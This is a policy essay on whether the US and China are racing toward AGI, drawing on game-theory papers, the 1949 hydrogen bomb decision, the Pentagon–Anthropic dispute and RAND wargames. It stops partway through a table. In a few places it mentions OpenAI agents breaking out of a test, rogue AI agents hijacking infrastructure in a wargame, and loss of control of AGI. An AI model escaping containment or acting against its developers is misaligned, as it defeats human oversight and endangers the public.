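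Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as human extinction. Those surveys covered advanced AI in general, not a race between two governments, so the 15% figure is only a rough proxy for the risk from racing. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

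### What the published models add

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which examines how competing teams choose their safety precautions. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), the model includes the teams' research capability, the enmity between them and how much they know about each other. Enmity raises the danger for much the same reason as setting the rival's victory at −100 does in the example. The more a team hates to lose, the more safety it will give up to avoid losing.

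They also found, as Roussel and colleagues summarise it, that teams that know too much about a rival's progress are more likely to skimp on safety. A team that learns it is slightly behind can see that dropping a few tests might put it ahead. This is a problem for armed forces, because their intelligence services exist to gather such information. But the effect depends on what each side learns. News that the rival is catching up is a reason to hurry, while in a stag hunt reliable news that the rival has stopped makes it safe to stop too, so much depends on whether each side can check the other's restraint.

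Abraham and colleagues built a model to give policymakers a neutral way to compare strategies. In the model, two countries each choose once between developing AGI at a baseline pace and going faster with less care over risks. Exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. That country gains a first-mover advantage, and the other still gets some benefit from using AGI once it spreads. Both countries tend to accelerate when the first-mover advantage is larger than the perceived risk of hurrying. If they perceive the risk as larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

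In the model, countries can slow down but cannot stop, since one of them always develops AGI. Both countries also see the same risks, so the model doesn't cover cases where only one is afraid. Still, the paper's prediction about how the race could end is useful. Incentives will favour acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate that rest on "common knowledge" of the dangers, meaning that each government understands the danger and knows that the other does too. Even if Trump were privately worried, his public dismissals would make it hard for Beijing to find out.

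In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing, then change its payoffs in three steps. They warn that the payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
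| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt the size of the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | On the border |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

The dangers of a race take up the longest part of their argument but do not change the type of game. The game changes only after they lower the value of winning and add the benefits of cooperation. Those benefits include joint safety research, a lower chance of war, and the possibility that states could deter one another from racing, for instance by threatening sabotage. A reader who expects little from cooperation with China would stop at the third row, where a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back but still does better by racing if its rival races.

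Their case could be stronger than it looks in the table. They subtract the dangers only when both states race, but a state that races alone can also lose control. In the worked example, the risk to a lone racer is what ends the prisoner's dilemma at q = 0.15.

They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. A state's own choice affects its rival's. If Washington races, Beijing may conclude that it must race too, and a false belief in a race could create a real one. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request has since weakened the point about investment.

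Katzke and Futerman also see the race as a stag hunt, but for different reasons. They accept the two main premises of people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these premises make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence can overpower any army, losing control of it would be about as bad as losing a war to it. It would also have to improve very fast to get so far ahead of everyone else's AI, leaving its developers little time to work out how to control it.

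A rational China would also see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see few ways to avoid such an attack. China might fail to grasp the significance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The Americans might conceal how close they were, but data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be close and the United States could easily lose.

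In their view, even an American victory could defeat its purpose, because the few people who controlled the system would have as much of an advantage over other Americans as over China. Officers who want to protect American democracy would have to consider this risk too.

They argue less convincingly that checks on compliance could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. A state also has to consider how badly it would do if it alone held back. In the worked example at q = 0.20, setting the rival's victory at −100 widens the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing from 80 points to 110, but it also raises the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint from 50% to 86%.

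*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also finds that risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation when a model includes them. These papers agree on much, partly because the same people wrote several of them. Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, the paper by Roussel and colleagues, and the paper by Rendall and colleagues on the dangers of a race.

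### How large the prize would be

Most of these arguments depend on whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Katzke and Futerman point out that this would be true only if the winner's capabilities jumped so quickly that nobody could catch up or interfere. The winner would also need some way to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

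James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI could protect an attacker from nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state without AGI would still have many ways to destroy some of an attacker's cities. It could disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks. If missile defences became too good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Its generals could also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, which no machine could predict.

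A state using AGI to attack a nuclear-armed rival would have to get an enormous number of things right at the first attempt, without being able to test the plan under real conditions. Fearon concludes that even with AGI, a state could not safely invade such a rival, and that developing AGI first would not bring a sudden advantage that could justify panic. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that the United States and China might both want to limit.

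Fearon makes a good case that AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He accepts that AGI might weaken nuclear forces as states deploy them today, and that states would then build more and different weapons to restore their ability to retaliate. That would be another arms race, which he expects to be dangerous and expensive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to doubt that winning the race would let a state dominate its rivals. Each new generation of AI may be only a little better than the last, so a state might need a lead of many generations. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because rivals can copy a leading model's behaviour by training their own models on its answers, or steal the model outright. The paper rates AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would stop the most determined government hackers. An intelligence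 explosion could still open a large gap quickly, but it would also make the result harder for anyone to control.

Restraint is easier when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. Suppose winning is worth 80 instead of 100, and losing is worth 20 instead of 0, because the loser keeps its nuclear deterrent and can buy or copy much of the technology. The prisoner's dilemma then ends when q reaches about 0.06 instead of 0.15, and restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does once q exceeds about 0.17 instead of 0.25. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks.

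Doubts about AGI's power can also weaken the case for restraint. An AGI that could not defeat a nuclear power might do less harm if it escaped, which would push the thresholds back up. But Fearon is writing about contests between states, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. An escaped system could do great damage without disarming a nuclear power.

Leaders' choices also depend on what they believe about the prize, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that a leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to disarm him may attack to prevent it, even if no such capability is possible. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may well disagree about who is ahead. Fearon's argument can therefore slow a race only if generals and presidents believe it.

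### Danger to the builder

A state that builds nuclear weapons mainly endangers other people. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a game in which a state loses 1 point by building the bomb and gains 2 by getting it before its rival. A state that builds alone therefore gains 1 point overall, while a state that doesn't build when its rival does loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. A state does better by building whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

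Using the bomb is different from racing to build it, because the other side can retaliate. Neither state wants to strike if the other will refrain, but a state that expects an attack may prefer to strike too, hoping to destroy some of the enemy's weapons. The author treats this choice as a stag hunt and thinks the race to build superintelligence is more like the stag hunt than like the race to build the bomb, because building superintelligence could itself destroy both sides.

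AGI could also cause harm before its builder had gained anything from it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 showed that an AI system can cause harm outside the laboratory before its developer releases it. A government that planned to build AGI first and work on controlling it afterwards might start that work too late.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, briefly faced a danger of this kind. Its physicists considered whether the first test might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. Discussing this possibility, the physicist Arthur Compton said "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. The project's calculations showed that the chance was very small, but nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for AGI.

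Compton feared a German victory, but he thought the end of humanity would be far worse. Someone who shared his view might put the rival's victory at −100 in the worked example and loss of control at −1,000. At any q above about 0.09, restraint would then be best whatever the rival did. Fear of the rival rules out restraint only for leaders who consider defeat nearly as bad as extinction. How bad a disaster would be also matters greatly in the LessWrong author's model, which counts the world without superintelligence as zero. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable only when the chance that building superintelligence ends in disaster passes 50%. If a disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

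### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country needs a large lead to slow down when its systems become dangerous and still finish first. On this view, a general who fears losing control of AGI should want his own side to go faster now so that it has time to be careful later. In the worked example, q would fall as the lead grew.

This has some support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that safety researchers may learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, and that future AI might do some of the research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher but disbanded the team responsible in 2024. The model by Roussel and colleagues also includes a front-runner that pauses because it is far enough ahead.

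Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the RAND collection, argues for speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as their systems become more capable. A racing government would also have reasons to hide its progress, so the race may not be as open as Kreps's argument requires.

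Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection to racing for the sake of safety is that it gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. If racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long. Suppose racing cuts the time before systems become dangerous from two years to one. The leader would have to stop for a year to recover the lost time, and it could do so safely only with a lead of more than a year. The estimates given earlier of the American lead over Chinese open models are all well under a year.

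Much safety research is also useful only if someone is willing to act on it. Tests can show that a model is too dangerous to use, but that achieves little if the developer feels unable to stop. Competition makes stopping harder, and a country that has spent years telling its companies and commanders to hurry may find it hard to change course.

The lead could also disappear before anyone used it. A rival falling behind might steal the leading model. If it could not, Katzke and Futerman think it would be more likely to attack. They expect a rival to refrain from attacking only if it still thinks it can win, and a race that close would leave no spare time for safety.

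Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if the United States slowed down while it was still ahead, when its newest systems were most impressive and its companies had the most to gain from continuing.

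## Why armed forces tend to answer a threat by building: the hydrogen bomb decision and AI

In October 1949 the United States had the kind of lead in nuclear weapons that Aschenbrenner wants it to have in AI. It had a stockpile of atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had tested only one. The government's scientific advisers urged it not to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Harry Truman ordered the work to continue.

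When Truman decided whether to build the hydrogen bomb, he chose among options that large organisations had prepared for him, and organisations that exist to fight wars find some options easier to prepare than others. Game theory leaves this out because it treats a state as one person making a choice.

### How a threat becomes a programme

Military planners usually prepare for the worst case, because underestimating an enemy may lose a war, while overestimating one wastes money. Intelligence officers can also judge a rival's capabilities more confidently than its leaders' intentions, so planners tend to assume that the rival will build whatever it can. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and a cautious planner will prepare for the early dates.

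Armed forces also organise themselves around rivals. American officers in the Pacific spend their careers studying and deterring China's forces, so a warning about China reaches colleagues whose job is to act on it. No American command's main task is to ensure that an American laboratory keeps control of its models, so an officer worried about that would first have to find someone responsible for it. The steering committee on AGI might qualify, but it is temporary.

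Competition for funding gives armed forces a reason to answer a threat by building weapons. Truman kept defence budgets tight in the late 1940s, and *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, an official history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes how fiercely the services competed for money, with especially bitter quarrels between the Air Force and the Navy. A general who answered the Soviet threat with a new bomber could ask Congress to pay for it, but proposing mutual restraint would have left him with nothing to request, and another service might have taken his share of the budget.

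Secrecy then limits who can object. Most people allowed to see the details of a secret weapon work on it or fund it, and outsiders who doubt its value can't examine the evidence. The Pentagon's classified request for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" is a current example.

Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces also prefer offensive plans, because an attacker can follow its own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's and because such plans justify larger budgets and more independence from civilians. Jack Snyder found the same preference in the French, German and Russian war plans that failed in 1914. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) he traced it partly to officers' training, which teaches them to look for threats and so makes war seem more likely than it is.

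In the 1990s, Scott Sagan applied these ideas to nuclear weapons. He argued that officers are more open than civilians to preventive war, because people who expect a war eventually would rather fight it while they are ahead. In 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviet hydrogen bomb arsenal became dangerous. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, condemned the idea, and President Eisenhower ruled out preventive war later that year.

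### Where soldiers are cautious

Ridgway was not unusual. Richard Betts, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), compared the advice that American officers and civilians gave after 1945 about using force. The officers were generally no keener than the civilians to intervene, but once a president had decided to fight, they wanted to use more force and use it sooner. Officers also had more influence when they advised against a war than when they advised for one.

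Betts was writing about using weapons, not acquiring them. A general who refuses to fight without overwhelming strength has a good reason to ask for more weapons in peacetime, so he can be cautious about war and still speed up an arms race.

Soldiers sometimes neglect weapons they dislike. Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that Britain and Germany held back from gas warfare in the Second World War partly because gas did not suit the way their armies had learned to fight. Gas drifts with the wind, so a commander can't be sure whom it will hit. An officer might object to an AI system for a similar reason if its makers could not say what it would do. This argument for restraint may be the most likely to persuade soldiers, because it does not depend on trusting the enemy. But it would only keep the system out of the armed forces, and a company could still develop it for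 other customers.

Frightened civilians can also make armed forces act against their own preferences. One of Posen's cases is Britain in the 1930s, where ministers who feared German bombers made the Royal Air Force spend more on fighters, although its commanders preferred bombers.

Fear of a rival also doesn't guarantee that a bureaucracy will move quickly. In August 2025, former Pentagon officials Plumb and Horowitz (2025) complained in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the department was still experimenting with commercial AI even where the tools had been shown to work. The department had just moved its main AI office from the senior leadership to the research organisation, which they expected to add delays. In the one success they reported, a programme that gathers battlefield data for commanders went from widespread criticism to a basic working version in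 18 months, and the forces were using it around the world six months later.

Plumb used to run that office, so she had reason to resent its demotion. But by then American officials had been warning about Chinese AI for years without getting the Pentagon to move quickly. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy was an attempt to change this.

### The scientists' advice

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. American aircraft detected the fallout, and Truman told the public in September. Within weeks, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies were pressing the government to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse light ones, and adding more fuel makes the explosion larger.

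The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do. Eight of them met in Washington on October 29 and 30 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. They consulted several officers, including General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, Bradley thought the hydrogen bomb's value would be mainly psychological.

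Even the General Advisory Committee (1949), whose members were the best-known opponents of the hydrogen bomb, answered the Soviet test by recommending that the United States build more weapons of other kinds. They wanted more uranium and plutonium, new reactors and a greater effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also strongly favoured the "booster", which uses a little fusion to improve an atomic bomb.

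They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years. The finished weapon would probably be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and could devastate hundreds of square miles. Its size would be limited only by what could carry it, and a ship could deliver a larger one than an aircraft could. They were not sure that it would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

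All eight opposed an all-out programme, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They considered it a potential "weapon of genocide" whose dangers outweighed any military advantage. They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians ever used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

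Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, were at least as harsh about the weapon, but they tied American restraint to the Soviet response. They proposed that Truman invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop it. They argued that inspectors would not be essential, because a country would have to test the bomb before relying on it, and other countries could probably detect the test. If someone broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

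Fermi and Rabi were proposing a strategy for a stag hunt. The United States would hold back as long as the Soviet Union did, and would have a way to find out if the Soviets stopped holding back. But the pledge would not have prevented secret research, so the Soviet Union could have done everything short of a test before anyone noticed, and the United States would then have started behind. That would have mattered less if atomic bombs were enough to deter a country with a few hydrogen bombs, as the two physicists thought they were.

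### The Chiefs' case and Truman's order

On November 23, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied in a memorandum to Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They also saw an urgent need to find out whether such an explosion was possible. The scientists had explained that only a test could settle this, which meant the country would have to build a bomb.

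The Chiefs reasoned from the worst case and did not need evidence of a Soviet programme to do so. In a second paper, in January, they answered the moral objections. They thought it foolish to argue about whether one weapon was more immoral than another when war itself was immoral, and warned that other countries would see renunciation as weakness. Truman told an aide that the paper made a lot of sense.

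Yet the armed forces had not started the campaign. They had shown little interest in a hydrogen bomb before the Soviet test, and the people who pushed hardest that autumn were physicists, members of Congress and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss based the case for building the bomb on the rule that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He considered it unwise to renounce "unilaterally" any weapon that an enemy could be expected to get. Cameron Stanley made nearly the same argument about AI in 2026.

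Three of the other commissioners disagreed with him. The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that it could not settle the question itself (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), and he turned to a committee of Johnson, Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. Almost all of this happened in secret, although a senator had let slip on television that the government was working on a hydrogen bomb. The scientists had asked the government to declassify enough for Truman to explain the issue to the public, but he made his decision without explaining it.

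The committee met Truman on January 31, 1950. Lilienthal spoke against a quick decision, and Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. His advisers said they could, and he said that left him no choice. The meeting took about seven minutes. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), released the same day, says he has directed the commission "to continue its work", and that the work will go on until there is a satisfactory plan for international control. The American plan for such control had already failed at the United Nations.

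Nobody yet knew how to make the weapon. Teller's original design turned out not to work, and it was early 1951 before he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that would, using an atomic bomb to compress fusion fuel in a separate stage. Before the first full test, a panel of consultants appointed by Acheson suggested postponing it while the government explored an agreement with Moscow, but officials rejected the idea.

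| Date | Country | Explosive power | What the test achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29, 1949 | Soviet Union | about 20 kilotons | First Soviet atomic bomb |
| November 1, 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | First two-stage device, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | about 400 kilotons | Bomb with layers of fusion fuel, small enough for an aircraft |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | Two-stage design that an aircraft could carry |
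| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet two-stage bomb |

The scientists' forecast of an American bomb within five years was sound. They doubted the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, but it took about six years.

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, by then led by Strauss, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, ending his access to nuclear secrets. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the issues at the hearing that preceded the decision. Officials who privately doubted a weapon could see that opposing it openly might harm their careers.

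### Whether restraint had a chance

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, thought the United States could have safely followed its advisers. In *The Advisors* (1976), he considered the case in which Truman waited and the Soviet Union went ahead. He expected that a Soviet test in 1953 would have set off an American crash programme, which would have produced a two-stage bomb at about the time the Soviets got theirs. Until then the United States would have had plenty of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design, tested in November 1952, that was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

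McGeorge Bundy, who was secretary to Acheson's panel and later national security adviser, also believed the government had made a mistake. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), he faulted it for never seriously exploring an agreement with Moscow.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity, and would have carried on in both cases. David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), supports this view by showing that Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb in the late 1940s, before Truman made his decision. Less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, however, the Soviet government ordered its designers to build the bomb, so Truman may have sped up a programme that would have existed anyway.

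York and Sakharov could both be right. Stalin would probably have rejected the pledge or broken it, but York's argument still holds if the United States was far enough ahead to wait and see with little risk. The tests suggest it probably was. However, York knew how the Soviet programme turned out. In January 1950, the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb four years earlier than American intelligence expected, and a president who waited would have had to trust estimates from the same people.

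By the same reasoning, the United States could accept the risk of holding back on AGI if it were confident of catching up after a Chinese breakthrough. That confidence is harder to justify with AGI than with the hydrogen bomb, which did not help anyone design the next one. A system that speeds up AI research might widen its owner's lead while the other side was still reacting.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

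The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 began over who could limit the military use of AI. The company had a $200 million contract, and its Claude models were in use on classified networks. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times report carried by The Inquirer, Pentagon officials said Anthropic had first presented them with 25 pages of restrictions. By February only two restrictions were left, which barred the military from using Claude for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight.

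Hegseth rejected both. He told Amodei that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the government uses its missiles. Chalfant (2026) recounts in *Debatable* that Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop its conditions or lose the contract, and that the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate. Amodei refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its products from military use. The ban contradicted the earlier threat to compel cooperation, which implied that the forces could not do without Claude.

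In early March, after the ban was announced but before the formal paperwork was sent, the armed forces were still relying on Claude for operations in Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*. Michael Horowitz warned that the dispute could waste some of the experience the forces had gained with AI in combat. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected some disruption but thought other models would be adequate. By August, Pentagon officials said they had replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that had used it.

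If the Pentagon had wanted only to have the best AI as soon as possible, it would have accepted two restrictions that might never have constrained it. Hegseth gave up a leading product to defend his department's right to decide how to fight. Posen's theory predicts something like this, since he thought military organisations value their independence as well as their size. But Hegseth is a civilian, and his quarrel with Amodei was also personal. Congress was divided over the company's limits. Senator Angus King called them "common sense", while Senator Mike Rounds, who had proposed the committee on AGI, said it was too early to tell whether the technology needed more.

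Mythos made the ban much harder to keep. Anthropic announced the model only about two months after the break, and officials realised that they had cut the military off from what might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet made. "Panic set in," a former official told the Times. The National Security Agency got permission to use versions of the model on an "experimental" basis. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons software by September 1, but within a month it told them to stand by.

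Officials were alarmed that an enemy could use a model like Mythos to break into protected networks, but they wanted that ability for themselves, and they expected China to have something similar within months. Strauss had reasoned the same way about the hydrogen bomb. But in 1949 nobody had a hydrogen bomb, and American restraint might at least have delayed the first one. Mythos already existed, and would still have existed if the agency had stopped using it, while American networks would have been harder to defend. This makes the case for keeping such a tool stronger than the case for racing to develop the next one.

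Officials also mostly recognised the danger of an enemy having a similar tool. They were not reacting to a fear that Mythos might escape control.

### Who sets the pace

AI differs from nuclear weapons in who decides whether to build it, though John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has said it would not be wrong to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". In 1950 the American government owned the uranium, the laboratories and the bombs, so one order from Truman could settle whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Hegseth cannot start or stop the development of AGI by giving his own department an order, because companies decide what to train. They sell the results to the public and update many of their leading models every week. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms, which suggests it depended little on the money.

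The armed forces mostly have to keep up with what the companies release. A Pentagon official told the Times that the department had recently started using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This sped up the military's adoption of the model but did not speed up AI development.

The military's fears may affect the pace more through regulation. In May 2026 Trump dropped a draft order that would have required companies to submit their models for a safety review of up to 90 days. Advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, had persuaded him that the review would help Chinese competitors. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people in the administration responded by asking about China. They believed the American lead was about six months, so a 90-day delay would have used up half of it.

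Fear of the technology has also led the government to act, though not for long. In June, after Mythos had alarmed officials, the administration cut off access to it for foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had built it, and lifted the ban two weeks later. In August it told the leading companies that it would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems and nuclear communications. The reviews exempt open models, which users can modify, and many Chinese models are open.

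A president who wanted a pledge like Fermi and Rabi's today would therefore have to bind several competing firms as well as the armed forces. The firms would keep competing even if every general in both countries favoured restraint.

### How players reacted in exercises

No state has yet faced a rival that was about to get AGI, but researchers have asked officials to imagine it. RAND runs two-hour exercises in which 10 to 16 players, usually playing cabinet-level officials, advise the president. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. Girven says the games are meant to prepare for a crisis, not predict one.

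Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of the scenario closest to the hydrogen bomb decision, in which American intelligence learns that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks the government for help. The players often wanted to invest more, relax energy regulations and consider giving the laboratories access to classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive steps, even though this would mean "short-circuiting" the government's normal procedures.

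Players who worried more about falling behind China than about the danger to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Strauss and Fermi split the same way, and the split fits the game theory. But players may have held these opinions before the exercise, so it can't show that a new fear would change anyone's mind.

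A different scenario gives better evidence on that, because it changes who the enemy is partway through. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs in which hackers of unknown origin take over vehicles, robots and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Players who considered China responsible called the attack an act of war and wanted to move first against Chinese forces around Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to shut down networks and contain it. They recognised that they could not do both. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame.

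So whether the players favoured confrontation depended on the threat. But in the first week of a real attack, officials might not know the cause, and armed forces that plan for the worst case would probably suspect China. This is why the players wanted better ways to trace an attack.

Only 17 of the 50 players in those four runs were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. One run had a single official among its 12 players. Most of the serving officials were civil servants, with several from the military. RAND also invited people partly for their interest in AI, so they had probably thought about loss of control more than a typical general has. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a more recent set of ten exercises with 119 participants, but those dealt with an AI-generated virus, not a race.

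Other researchers have run a longer game called Intelligence Rising, in which players play governments, including China's, and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. They found that races tended to make the game world less stable and that good outcomes usually required rivals to cooperate, although players often struggled to make agreements last. These findings rest largely on what three facilitators remembered and concluded. The players also start with the goal of developing radically transformative AI, so it is not surprising that many race.

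## How a rival reads the alarm: from the missile gap to talk of striking data centres

The players in RAND's exercises had to work out what a Chinese AGI programme meant for the United States. Chinese officials have the same problem when they read American budgets, speeches and reports. They might conclude from American alarm about AGI that the United States is too determined to challenge, or that they are in danger and had better hurry.

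### Two models of a rival

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes two ways a rival may react when an alarmed state arms itself. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness, and it holds back because the new weapons show that the state will resist. The worst mistake in this model is to look weak, as Britain and France did in 1938 when they let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In the spiral model, the rival mostly wants to be safe. It sees the weapons as a threat and builds more of its own, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

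The models lead to opposite policies, showing strength to stop an aggressor or making concessions to calm a frightened state. If leaders misjudge the rival, strength will provoke a state that is only frightened, and concessions will encourage an aggressor. Jervis thought each model fitted some rivals, so the choice depends on what the rival wants, which is the hardest thing for intelligence services to judge. He also noticed that leaders keep spirals going by assuming the rival knows their intentions are peaceful. When it arms in response, they conclude that it must be planning to attack.

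Weapons can supply some of the missing evidence. In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis asked whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Neighbours can see that a state that builds only fortresses cannot invade them, but a state might build tanks for attack or defence.

| | Defence is easier | Attack is easier |
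|---|---|---|
| Others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones | Safest | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states get a warning |
| Others cannot tell | Arming causes some alarm, but both sides can be fairly secure | Most dangerous |

It is hard to tell whether an AI system is meant for defence or attack. The National Security Agency, for example, has used Mythos both to protect American systems and to probe foreign ones. A Chinese analyst who knew only that the agency had the model could not tell which purpose mattered more. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that even civilian and military AI often work identically. Inspectors trying to distinguish them would need access to both military and company secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and firms agree to make military AI recognisable, with watermarks or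 separate hardware. That would help, but a clearly labelled military system could still be meant for either defence or attack.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about the most dangerous case, a project to build superintelligence, which they expect to look very different from civilian AI and to stand apart from the rest of the economy. This might be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is less true of companies that pursue AGI with the same chips and data centres that serve their customers. If Beijing did identify a superintelligence project, it would probably be more frightened, because the project's purpose would be to overtake everyone else.

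Whether AI makes attack easier is still in dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that it could help states invent biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Fearon thinks defenders could counter most of this. If Chinese leaders share the analysts' fears, they will make decisions as if AI belongs in the most dangerous cell of Jervis's table.

### The missile gap

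On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later, a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground as early as 1959. American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have.

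| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 | Up to 10 prototypes |
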